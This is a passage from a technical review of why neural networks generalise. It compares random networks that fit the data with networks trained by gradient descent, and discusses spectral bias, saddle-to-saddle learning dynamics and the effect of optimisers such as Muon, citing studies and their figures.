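| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |

The clock explains why 5,000 epochs made so little difference. Training for 17 times as long advances the clock only 17-fold, whereas raising the learning rate tenfold advances it a hundredfold. The clock for the weight penalty also predicts the gap well. At a batch size of 128, two recipes with different learning rates and penalties both give $T_{L_2}\approx0.94$, and their gaps are similar, at 17.4 and 18.5 points.

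The clocks are only a rough guide. Das and colleagues proved their results for linear networks, and they describe the formulas as an organising principle for their experiments, not a complete theory of ResNets. Even in the small model, the clock for adaptive steps can stop. When Adam used the whole dataset at every step, $D$ rose from −35 to about −27 and then stayed there, because the gradient vanished once the model fitted its target. With small batches, the gradients did not vanish, and $D$ rose to about zero.

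### Step size or function complexity

Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity preference that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the parameter-function map at initialisation. Their experiments can't establish this, because they measured accuracy and weight size but not the complexity of any function. Their networks also probably differed little in complexity at the start, because batch normalisation, like layer normalisation, leaves a network's function nearly unchanged when a layer's weights are multiplied by a constant.

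The appendix to the same paper acknowledges this, and adds that the rescaling still affects the optimiser. The reason is a short calculation. If $f(cW)=f(W)$ for any positive $c$, then the slope at $cW$ is $1/c$ times the slope at $W$. An SGD step is therefore $c$ times smaller, while the weights are $c$ times larger, so the relative change in the weights is

$$\frac{\eta/c}{c}=\frac{\eta}{c^2}$$

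times what it would be with a learning rate of 1 and $c=1$. Going from $\sigma_w=0.1$ to 2.5 makes the weights 25 times larger and the relative steps 625 times smaller.

If step size is what matters, networks with the same value of $\eta/\sigma_w^2$ should reach similar accuracy even when their initialisation scales differ. This can be checked using the published results for SGD with a batch size of 128 and no weight penalty.

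| $\eta/\sigma_w^2$ | Accuracy with smaller $\sigma_w$ (%) | Accuracy with larger $\sigma_w$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.0 ($\eta=0.001$, $\sigma_w=0.1$) | 84.8 ($\eta=0.1$, $\sigma_w=1$) |
| 0.03–0.04 | 82.8 ($\eta=0.01$, $\sigma_w=0.5$) | 81.7 ($\eta=0.1$, $\sigma_w=1.8$) |
| 0.010–0.016 | 75.6 ($\eta=0.01$, $\sigma_w=1$) | 77.2 ($\eta=0.1$, $\sigma_w=2.5$) |
| 0.003–0.004 | 72.7 ($\eta=0.001$, $\sigma_w=0.5$) | 67.8 ($\eta=0.01$, $\sigma_w=1.8$) |
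| 0.0010–0.0016 | 67.5 ($\eta=0.001$, $\sigma_w=1$) | 64.3 ($\eta=0.01$, $\sigma_w=2.5$) |

The results agree closely in the first three rows, but in the last two the larger scale does three to five points worse, so something besides step size may contribute. The final layer could be one cause. It usually has no normalisation after it, so larger weights there make the starting outputs larger and push the network towards the lazy regime. But most of the fall from 85.0% to 58.6% seems to come from taking very small steps from nearly the same starting function. Small steps would also explain why a weight penalty helps so much, since it shrinks large weights and so makes the steps larger relative to the weights.

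Adam's results also fit this explanation. Its steps do not shrink with the gradient as SGD's do, so large weights reduce the size of its steps relative to the weights by a factor of 25 rather than 625. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs and $\sigma_w=2.5$, a typical initial weight is about 0.08. At a learning rate of 0.001, Adam would move a weight that far in about 80 steps in one direction, which is about a quarter of the 313 steps in an epoch at a batch size of 128.

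The study therefore provides little evidence about the second proposition of neural redshift. In a normalised ResNet, $\sigma_w$ is probably a poor way to vary preferred complexity, so neither the large gap under SGD nor its absence under the tuned recipe shows whether preferred complexity carries over. The ResNet-9 experiments also compared only networks with the same architecture. The common-cause account predicts that different starts will lead one architecture to the same accuracy, as they did under the tuned recipe.

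Networks without normalisation would give a better test, especially tanh networks, whose initial complexity does depend on $\sigma_w$. Teney and colleagues' experiments suggest that Adam doesn't always erase the effect of the initial weight scale in such networks. They trained tanh networks to fit a photograph, and the results still depended on the initial weights, though Adam used all the training pixels at every step and so had no randomness between batches. Continuing Mingard and colleagues' tanh runs at $\sigma_w=8$ after the networks fit the data, with small batches and a weight penalty, would show whether the networks' complexity falls. But the penalty would also shrink the weights, which lowers the complexity the networks are biased towards, so a simpler final function would not by itself show that the prior over functions had stopped mattering.

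## Do random networks that fit the data generalise as well as trained ones?

If the prior over functions explains why networks generalise, random networks that fit the training data should generalise about as well as those trained by gradient descent. One could test this by drawing random weights repeatedly, keeping the first network that fits every training example, and measuring its accuracy on new ones. That accuracy would depend only on the architecture, the weight distribution and the data, because there is no starting function or training path to affect it.

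Researchers call this procedure guess-and-check. In Bayesian terms, it samples from the posterior. According to the volume hypothesis, weight settings that generalise well fill most of the space of settings that fit the training data. If this is true, guess-and-check will usually find a network that generalises well.

Random networks that fit the data are hard to find by sampling. A function picked uniformly at random fits 16 yes-or-no labels about once in 65,000 attempts and 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes and 30 examples, the chance is $10^{-30}$. Random networks don't pick functions uniformly, but their chance of fitting the data also shrinks roughly exponentially as examples are added. Direct tests therefore use tiny training sets, and studies of larger ones need theory or approximation.

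### How many examples guess-and-check needs

Suppose that a random draw of the weights computes the target function with probability $p$. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that $p$ limits the error of guess-and-check, however many weights the network has. The argument has three steps:

1. The target fits any correctly labelled training set, and it turns up after about $1/p$ draws. Guess-and-check therefore stops by then, so in effect it chooses from a list of about $1/p$ functions that does not depend on the data.
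2. A function with an error above $\epsilon$ gets $m$ independent examples right with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m\le e^{-\epsilon m}$.
3. The chance that any function on the list has such an error and still fits is at most $e^{-\epsilon m}/p$.

Setting this chance equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most about

$$\epsilon\approx\frac{\ln(1/p)+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

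For $p=2^{-100}$ and $\delta=0.05$, the numerator is $69.3+3.0=72.3$, so an error of at most 10% takes about 720 examples. The exact theorem replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $3\ln(2/\delta)$ to account for the random number of draws, raising this to about 800. Nobody could make $2^{100}$ draws, but the result still describes the networks that make up the space of solutions.

For the same $p$ and nearly all training sets, it also limits networks with an error above 10% to about 1.2% of the fitting volume with 1,000 examples and about three millionths with 1,500.

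Random labels do not contradict the bound. The average probability of a labelling of $m$ examples is $2^{-m}$, so for a typical random labelling the bound on the error is at least about $\ln 2=0.69$. That is worse than guessing, so the bound does not rule out chance-level error.

Berchenko (2024) reasoned similarly about randomly drawn trees that compute yes-or-no functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains that the 2024 paper's "naive algorithm" is equivalent to guess-and-check.

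### When the target is likely enough

The bound is useful only if $p$ is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues show that $p$ is large enough when a much narrower network, which they call the teacher, could have produced the labels. They assume that each weight takes one of $Q$ values, including zero, with equal probability.

A network with 20 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, one output and no biases has 2,100 weights, but copying a teacher with three hidden neurons fixes only 160 of them. Three of the network's hidden neurons need the right 60 input weights and three output weights, and the other 97 need output weights of zero. The 1,940 input weights of those 97 neurons can have any values because they don't affect the output. With $Q=4$, $p$ is therefore at least $4^{-160}$, and about 2,250 examples are enough for an error of 10%. An argument that counts all the weights would require about 29,000.

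The saving is smaller in deeper networks, where switching off an unused neuron means setting all its connections to the teacher's neurons in the next layer to zero. If each neuron has its own scaling factor, which batch normalisation commonly supplies, setting that factor to zero switches the neuron off, and the number of examples needed then grows only linearly with the width of the large network.

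It is unknown whether real tasks have narrow teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that the bound would match ResNet-18's roughly 30% error on ImageNet only if there were a teacher with an eighth of the channels in each layer and about 241,000 weights. They add that ordinary training might fail to find such a small network even if it exists. So the theorem explains generalisation only if the target is simple for the architecture, which is close to the third proposition of neural redshift.

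With continuous weights, the chance of copying a teacher exactly is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, get round this by counting all the networks whose weights are close enough to the teacher's to give nearly the same outputs. They consider ReLU networks of width $W$ and depth $D$ and a teacher of width $w$ and depth $d$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error after $n$ examples is at most of order

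$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}.$$

The large network has about $W^2D$ weights, so this improves on counting them when $wd$ is much smaller than $W$.

They also allow an adversary to corrupt some of the labels. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the error on clean data is still at most roughly $W\epsilon$ for suitably deep networks, where $W$ is the number of neurons per layer. This bound is weak in practice. With 1,000 neurons per layer and 1% wrong labels, it is 10, but an error rate can't exceed 1.

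These theorems limit how badly random networks can do. They don't compare them with gradient descent, which might do much better.

### SGD compared with Bayesian sampling

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made that comparison one function at a time. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. They repeated this a million times from new random weights and identified each resulting function by its labels for 100 test images, which allows $2^{100}$ possible functions. Guess-and-check is infeasible with 10,000 examples, so they estimated its results using a Gaussian process, the limit of very wide networks.

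The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. 913 functions appeared in both samples, and they accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the draws from the Gaussian process. A function's probability under SGD was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under the Gaussian process, although the average probability of a function that fits the training data is about $10^{-30}$.

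An approximation based on the tangent kernel, which is meant to describe gradient descent, matched SGD less well, and the functions it found covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and with a recurrent network on film reviews. They conclude that the prior is the main source of generalisation and that the choice of optimiser has a second-order effect.

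The agreement is less surprising than the $2^{100}$ possible functions make it seem. Both methods label about 98 of the 100 test images correctly, so the functions they find differ only in a few mistakes. Mingard and colleagues report that some images are much harder than others and that mistakes on different images are nearly independent. Two accurate methods that tend to mislabel the same images will therefore produce many of the same functions. The Gaussian process uses no gradient descent, so the prior must still account for its high accuracy.

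However, the Gaussian process applies a stricter test than guess-and-check. To obtain the 1.61% figure, Mingard and colleagues treated the labels as the numbers 1 and −1, which favours functions whose outputs on the training images are close to those values. Guess-and-check accepts any output with the right sign, even one very close to zero. Experiments with small training sets suggest that this difference may matter.

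### Experiments with a few dozen examples

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested several methods that fit networks without gradients, including guess-and-check. With few training examples, these methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They concluded that generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser, and proposed the volume hypothesis to explain it.

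Teney and colleagues regard such results as evidence against explanations that rely on gradient descent. Their account would also explain the difference in volume. Simple functions take up most of the weight space of common architectures, so if the target is simple, most of the solutions that fit are likely to resemble it. If the target is complicated, or the architecture is biased towards complicated functions, most of the volume could belong to solutions that generalise badly. Pakman and colleagues likewise treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. They point out that how well weights that fit a training set generalise depends on the target.

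Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the initial weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. Peleg and Hein used each method to find 2,000 small convolutional networks that fit 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. With the wide range, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess-and-check hardly changed.

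Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as all the labels are right. The gradients then nearly vanish and SGD stops improving. Guess-and-check is unaffected because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks does not change the predicted labels.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already had no training errors, but SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case. More confident outputs lower the loss even when all the labels are already right, and SGD increased the margin, which is the distance between an image and the boundary where its predicted label changes. So in these experiments SGD did not sample evenly from the solutions that fit.

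A larger margin may not fully explain why the SGD networks were more accurate. After a single epoch, their margins were similar to those of the random networks, but they were still more accurate than random networks with the same estimated margin.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks, using up to 32 digits or 24 photographs for training. Making networks wider improved SGD but hardly affected guess-and-check. Making them deeper made guess-and-check worse, while SGD either stayed the same or got worse too. They therefore conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm of depth comes from the architecture.

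Random deep networks were also less likely to fit the training data, which Peleg and Hein interpret as a sign that these networks compute more complex functions. It is at least as plausible that they compute simpler ones. Extra ReLU layers make a random network's outputs for different images more alike, and a network that gives almost every image the same label can't fit examples from two classes. Measuring the complexity of the sampled networks would show which explanation is right.

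### Estimating volume without guessing

Physicists face a similar problem when they count the arrangements of a material's atoms that have a given energy. They estimate this number, called the density of states, with simulations that don't visit every arrangement. For networks, the states are weight settings, and the logarithm of their volume is called entropy.

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied the idea to a small MLP that classifies points arranged in spirals. Among networks without training errors, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four tasks. At low training loss, the most common networks generally did better than those trained by SGD. The journal version (2026) reports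 that the advantage is larger in narrower networks.

A follow-up, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), examined networks that had learned modular arithmetic and then memorised noisy data. Networks sampled from the high-entropy region kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW fell to about 75%. Networks that generalise equally well at first can therefore differ in how easily later training damages them.

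These results favour the volume hypothesis, but Peleg and Hein's count against it. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the conflict, so they tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

### How the density-of-states method works

Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1. The smallest, which they call the base model, has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. The number of weight settings is therefore finite, though far too large to list. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of settings that classify $A$ training images and $Q$ test images correctly. They estimated it with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the settings:

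1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and count the correct answers, $A'$ and $Q'$, of the new network.
2. Accept the change with probability $\min\big(1,\,g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$, using the current estimate of $g$.
3. Multiply the estimate of $g$ for the current pair of scores by a factor $f>1$.
4. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace $f$ with $\sqrt f$ and repeat, until $f$ is almost exactly 1.

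The second step makes the walk less likely to enter common combinations of scores and more likely to enter rare ones. If the estimate of $g$ were exact, this would cancel the differences in how common the combinations are, and the walk would visit them all equally often. The third step raises the estimate for combinations the walk visits too often, which makes further visits less likely.

To speed this up, several walks covered overlapping ranges of scores and occasionally exchanged networks. With 300 or 600 images, each walk still took 400 million to 970 million steps, and the longest run lasted almost four weeks.

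Among networks that fit all the training images, $g$ has a sharp peak at one level of test accuracy, so guess-and-check would almost always produce a network with about that accuracy. The peak became sharper as the training set grew.

For comparison, Pakman and colleagues trained the same networks with a method that stores a real-valued weight for each binary weight and updates the real-valued one with Adam. In the full-batch version, every step uses the whole training set.

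### Results from 30 to 600 examples

The table shows the results for the base model. The last column is the error rate of random sampling divided by that of full-batch gradient descent.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling (%) | Full-batch gradient descent (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
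| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues also tested a wider and a deeper network, and trained all three networks with small batches as well. In all 12 comparisons, the gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30. In four of them, however, the gap grew again between 300 and 600 images. With the deeper network on MNIST, for example, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3, then rose to 12.6. The trained networks' accuracy often varied by several points between runs, so these increases could be noise.

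Full-batch training usually did better than small batches, which means that the randomness of SGD is not what gives training its advantage here.

Whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more training images depends on how it is measured. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose for the wider network and the deeper one, but on Fashion-MNIST it fell for all three networks. A gap in percentage points has to shrink if both methods approach 100% accuracy, so the falling ratio on Fashion-MNIST is the stronger support for Pakman and colleagues' conclusion.

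The amount of data may also not fully explain why the earlier studies disagree. Pakman and colleagues describe Yang and colleagues' experiments as using large samples, which is consistent with the generalisation gap shrinking as data are added. But high-entropy networks generally did better than SGD in Yang and colleagues' tasks, whereas random sampling did worse in all of Pakman and colleagues' comparisons, even with 600 images. The amount of data could explain this conflict only if the gap reversed with more examples, and Pakman and colleagues' results show only that it narrows.

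The studies' results may differ partly because they define a good fit differently. Peleg and Hein required only correct labels, as did Pakman and colleagues. Yang and colleagues looked at networks with low training loss, which usually requires confident answers as well as correct ones, and Mingard and colleagues' Gaussian process favoured outputs near 1 or −1. Random networks compared well with SGD in these last two studies, which had the stricter requirement. Running guess-and-check on the same small training sets with and without a minimum margin would test this explanation. Peleg and Hein's comparison at equal margins suggests that SGD would still have some advantage.

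### Conflicting effects of width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied the question mathematically for matrix factorisation, a simple model that represents a table of numbers as a product of matrices. They proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices become wider, and described this as the first canonical case in which it is provably inferior to gradient descent. They also proved that it generalises better as the number of matrices increases. Experiments on other networks give a different picture:

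| Study | Effect of width on random sampling | Effect of depth on random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | Worse | Better |
| Peleg and Hein | Little change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Usually slightly better | Mixed |
| Zhang | Not reported | Better |

These findings may be compatible, because depth changes which functions are common among random networks, and whether that helps depends on the target. Multiplying many random matrices tends to give a matrix with a few dominant patterns, which probably suits the targets in matrix factorisation. In a ReLU classifier, added depth can make the output nearly constant, which is a poor match for data with two equally important classes. Together, the findings rule out a general rule that larger networks make random solutions better.

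### What the prior supplies and what training adds

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, offer a way to separate the two contributions. Let $A$ and $B$ be two regions of weight space with low training loss, such as one where networks generalise well and one where they don't. The odds that training ends in $A$ rather than $B$ are

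$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{trained}}(A)}{P_{\text{trained}}(B)}=\underbrace{\ln\frac{V(A)}{V(B)}}_{\text{volume}}+\underbrace{\ln\frac{\rho(A)}{\rho(B)}}_{\text{density}},$$

where $V$ is the probability of a region under random weights and $\rho$ is the average factor by which training raises the probability of settings in it. In the strong form of the volume hypothesis, the density term is zero when the training losses are equal. A weaker form requires only that the volume term be larger.

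If, for example, 10% of random solutions and 90% of trained ones exceed a given test accuracy, the volume term is −2.2 and the density term is 4.4, so training has overcome a prior that favoured the worse solutions. At a lower accuracy threshold, most random solutions might pass too, which would make the volume term positive. Peleg and Hein's results contradict the strong form for their networks, but the weaker form can still hold at a low threshold even if it fails at a high one.

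In raw accuracy too, the prior can account for most of the improvement over guessing, while training can still remove more than half of the remaining errors. With 16 digits, guessing gives 50%, random sampling 82.8% and well-initialised SGD 96.3%. Random sampling therefore achieves 71% of SGD's improvement over guessing, but SGD makes 78% fewer errors. In Pakman and colleagues' base model on MNIST, where guessing gives 10%, the corresponding share rises from 38% with 30 images to 83% with 600. Even with 600 images, the trained networks make 54% fewer errors than the random ones.

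These figures may not hold for ordinary networks. Six hundred images are only 1% of the standard MNIST training set, and the gap for the base model fell by just 3.1 points between 300 and 600 images, so it could level off well above zero. Mingard and colleagues found similar errors with 10,000 images, but they used an approximation for very wide networks instead of sampling random ones.

Binary weights limit the inference in other ways. They have no adjustable scale, so the experiments can't test how $\sigma_w$ affects the outcome. They also can't be zero, so Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly apply. And because gradient descent can't make small changes to a binary weight, it needs a workaround that may make it less effective than in ordinary networks, so the gap could be larger with continuous weights.

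When choosing an architecture, it matters more that random networks rank the options in the same order as trained ones than that they generalise equally well. With 600 images, random sampling and full-batch gradient descent both ranked the wider network first, the base model second and the deeper network last on both datasets. With 30 or 300 images the orders differed, and on MNIST with 300 the deeper network was the best under random sampling and the worst under gradient descent. Many of the differences in accuracy are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the agreement at 600 images is only weak evidence. The rankings are also by accuracy, and Pakman and colleagues did not measure the complexity of the functions. SGD could favour larger margins than random sampling does without changing how the architectures rank by complexity.

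## What do accounts based on gradient descent explain?

In most direct comparisons, trained networks made fewer mistakes on new examples than random networks that fit the same data. Gradient descent therefore seems to contribute something beyond the prior over functions. The main theories about that contribution rely on the gradient itself rather than the randomness of SGD, so they are compatible with the finding that full-batch training often works as well as small-batch training. Several also depend on the architecture, much as neural redshift does.

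### Low frequencies first

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 neurons on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest.

In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found the same order on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks that included VGG16, a large convolutional design. Because a full Fourier transform is impractical with so many inputs, they blurred the target function by averaging its values over similar images, and did the same to the network's output. The error in the blurred part fell much faster than the error in the remainder.

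Neural networks tend to learn low frequencies first, but many other step-by-step methods do not share this order. The Jacobi method, a standard way to solve differential equations, removes high-frequency errors first. Xu and colleagues attribute the order in neural networks to the smoothness of common activation functions, which is a property of the architecture.

The order of learning matters most when the labels contain noise. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two MNIST digits after adding a wave to the labels. A slow wave harmed performance on clean held-out data. With a fast wave, held-out error fell early in training and rose again as the network began to fit the wave, so stopping early worked well. Neural redshift does not predict this dip, because it describes the function at the end of training, not the order in which the network learns its parts.

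### How fast each part of the error shrinks

In a very wide network the tangent kernel, which measures how much a correction at one input changes the output at another, stays almost fixed during training. One can then calculate the speed of learning exactly. Let $e_t$ be the list of errors on $n$ training examples after $t$ steps, and let $\mathbf K$ be the table of kernel values between those examples. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

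$$e_{t+1}=e_t-\frac{\eta}{n}\,\mathbf K\,e_t .$$

Some patterns of error, called modes, keep their shape when multiplied by $\mathbf K/n$ and change only in size. The factor by which mode $i$ changes is its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. If the errors contain an amount $a_i$ of this mode, then

$$a_i(t)=(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\,a_i(0)\approx e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,a_i(0).$$

The error in each mode shrinks independently, at its own rate. If $\eta\lambda_i=0.01$, removing 90% of the error in that mode takes about 230 steps. A mode with a hundredth of that eigenvalue takes about 23,000 steps. In common networks, smooth modes have large eigenvalues and rapidly varying ones have small eigenvalues, which produces spectral bias.

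Yang and Salman calculated the eigenvalues for networks with $d$ inputs that are each −1 or 1. For these inputs, the modes are products such as $x_1$ or $x_1x_2x_3$, and the eigenvalue depends only on the number $k$ of inputs in the product. For large $d$, it is proportional to $d^{-k}$. With 128 inputs, learning a product of three inputs therefore takes about $128^2$, or 16,000, times as many steps as learning a single input, up to a constant factor that depends on the architecture.

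The eigenvalues also affect the final function, even if training continues until no errors remain. Among all the changes to the starting function that would fit the data, gradient descent finds the one with the smallest value of

$$\sum_i \frac{b_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $b_i$ is the amount of mode $i$ in the change. Modes with small eigenvalues are expensive, so the network uses them only as far as the data require. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) likewise compares spectral bias to a penalty of this form.

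### The same eigenvalues in untrained networks

Where the eigenvalues come from makes spectral bias only partly a rival to neural redshift. Suppose that one trains just the last layer of a very wide network. Yang and Salman explain that the kernel governing this training is the same one that describes the outputs of the random network. With random weights, the network computes

$$f=\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\;\omega_i\,u_i ,$$

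where $u_i$ is mode $i$ written as a function and each $\omega_i$ is an independent draw from a standard bell curve. A mode with a hundredth of the eigenvalue is typically a tenth as large in the untrained function, and gradient descent takes a hundred times as long to learn it. The activation function, the depth and the weight scale determine both.

When all the layers are trained, the relevant kernel is the tangent kernel, which depends on the same factors as the random network's kernel but has different eigenvalues. Yang and Salman found that it usually gives more of its total weight to products of many inputs, and less to constants and single inputs. In this respect, gradient descent on the whole network is less biased towards simple functions than the untrained network is. In their experiments, training the last layer alone was meaningfully better than training every layer only when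 the target was constant.

The kernel picture also agrees with neural redshift about the weight scale. In a ReLU network without biases, larger weights multiply every eigenvalue by the same factor, so the relative learning speeds of the modes don't change. In an erf network, larger weights and more layers make the eigenvalues more equal. In the 32-layer erf network, all the odd modes have the same eigenvalue, so training the last layer would fit them at the same rate, with no spectral bias. In Teney and colleagues' sine model, every frequency has the same eigenvalue on average, which explains why training did not give the model a preference for low frequencies.

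Yang and Salman also proved that, in any MLP with these inputs, including two more inputs in a product never raises its eigenvalue. An MLP's bias toward simple modes can therefore disappear but can't reverse, even if most of its functions are complex.

They tested whether the kernel predicts which architecture suits a task. For 128 inputs, they calculated what share of the kernel's total weight falls on products of $k$ inputs, then trained ReLU networks of various depths on targets built from such products. The best depth increased with $k$, as the calculation predicted, although the kernel's share was only loosely related to the error. This comes closer to an advance prediction than the experiments with prefactors did, but it requires knowing $k$ for the target.

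When the kernel changes during training, the eigenvalues at initialisation no longer determine the outcome. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) argues that simplicity should then be measured relative to the data rather than by fixed Fourier frequencies.

Rahaman and colleagues also moved the weights of trained networks in random directions and found that the high frequencies in the learned functions disappeared before the low ones. They concluded that weights producing high frequencies fill only a small volume of the weight space. This evidence does not depend on a fixed kernel or on the order of learning. So the best-known study of spectral bias had already traced part of the bias to the weight space, where Teney and colleagues later looked for it.

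### Starting with a linear classifier

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain. Let $F$ be the network's predictions, $L$ the linear classifier's predictions and $Y$ the correct labels. Their measure is

$$\mu=I(F;Y)-I(F;Y\mid L).$$

Here $I(F;Y)$ is the information, in bits, that the network's predictions give about the labels. The second term is the information they still give to someone who already knows the linear classifier's predictions.

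On one task, the network had to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. When it first performed as well as the linear classifier, that classifier explained 80% of its performance, compared with 31% for a random classifier with the same success rate. The network later learned more than the linear classifier could, but it retained the linear part even after fitting every training example. This helps to explain why a network can fit some wrong labels and still generalise.

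The result is about the useful part of the network's predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that the boundary between predicted classes may still be very complicated. The kernel picture also predicts an early linear stage, because linear modes have large eigenvalues in common networks. It does not explain why learning sometimes stops for long periods and then speeds up.

### Small weights and successive saddles

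*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) attributes pauses in learning to the shape of the loss. When all the weights are zero, the gradient is typically zero too, but the loss falls in some directions away from that point, which makes it a saddle. A network with very small initial weights starts near this saddle, leaves it slowly, and then improves quickly until it approaches another saddle, where it computes a function that needs only one unit. As this process repeats, the network learns functions that need more units.

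Here, a function is simpler if it needs fewer units, where a unit is a neuron in a fully connected network and a filter in a convolutional one. So in a ReLU network with one input, the function gains bends as training proceeds.

Units join gradually because small differences grow. In a linear network with weights near zero, the strength of each pattern grows as $e^{st}$, where $s$ measures how strongly that pattern in the inputs predicts the outputs. If two patterns start at 0.001 and have $s=1$ and $s=0.5$, the second has reached only about 0.03 when the first reaches 1.

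In some other networks, units grow roughly according to $dv/dt=v^2$, so a small initial lead widens. If one unit starts at 0.0010 and another at 0.0009, the second is still at about 0.009 when the first reaches 1. The network then behaves almost as if it had one unit. It can stay close to this simpler behaviour because two neurons with identical weights get identical gradients and so remain identical.

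Larger random weights shorten the pauses, and with large enough ones the stages generally disappear. Whether a network learns in stages depends not just on the size of its starting weights but on how close they are to a configuration in which it acts as a narrower network. Zhang and colleagues gave linear networks large weights that formed only a few independent patterns, and these networks still learned in stages.

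Their analysis of the training path covers only certain two-layer networks, and they expect that tanh networks generally do not follow that path. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) extends the theory to two-layer ReLU networks trained on inputs that are all at right angles to one another.

This account and neural redshift make different predictions about how weight scale affects what ReLU networks learn. Changing the scale barely affects the complexity of random ReLU networks, but it should affect whether they learn in stages. Initial scale did have an effect in Teney and colleagues' photograph experiment, but that effect doesn't clearly support this account. Learning in less distinct stages should make the solution more complex, whereas Teney and colleagues suspect that large weights kept it too simple. They also used Adam, to which this account doesn't directly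 apply.

The architecture also matters because it determines what one unit can compute. A ReLU neuron can add only one bend, while a sine neuron can oscillate many times. A solution with few units therefore has low Fourier complexity only if its units do too.

### The same network with a different optimiser

The strongest evidence that the prior over functions is not enough comes from changing only the optimiser. Muon, an optimiser that has recently become popular for training language models, adjusts each update to a layer's weights so that the update is about equally large in every direction it covers. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version in linear networks. In these networks, gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first, while simplified Muon learns all patterns at once and at the same speed.

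They then trained a linear network with seven input sources, seven output sources and a shared layer in the middle. Every source represented the same four numbers in its own way, and the task was the same for every pair of sources. Training covered 14 of the 49 pairs. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but only SGD's solution also worked on the other 35 pairs. The shared layer used about four independent directions with SGD, which is the number the task needs, and many more with simplified Muon. Both optimisers trained the same architecture, so preferred complexity can't explain the difference.

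A network that learns the strongest pattern first does not always learn the simplest function first. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to each MNIST digit, whose position gave away the correct class. Although the pixel is a very simple feature, a convolutional network trained with SGD relied mainly on the shape of the digit, while one trained with Muon ended up relying more on the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, the SGD-trained network began relying on it sooner, and the Muon-trained network did better on digits without the pixel.

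These tasks are small and artificial, but the results complicate the finding of Das and colleagues that Muon largely removes the effect of the initialisation scale. An optimiser can make networks less dependent on their initialisation without making them favour simpler solutions.

### Large margins, small weights and low rank

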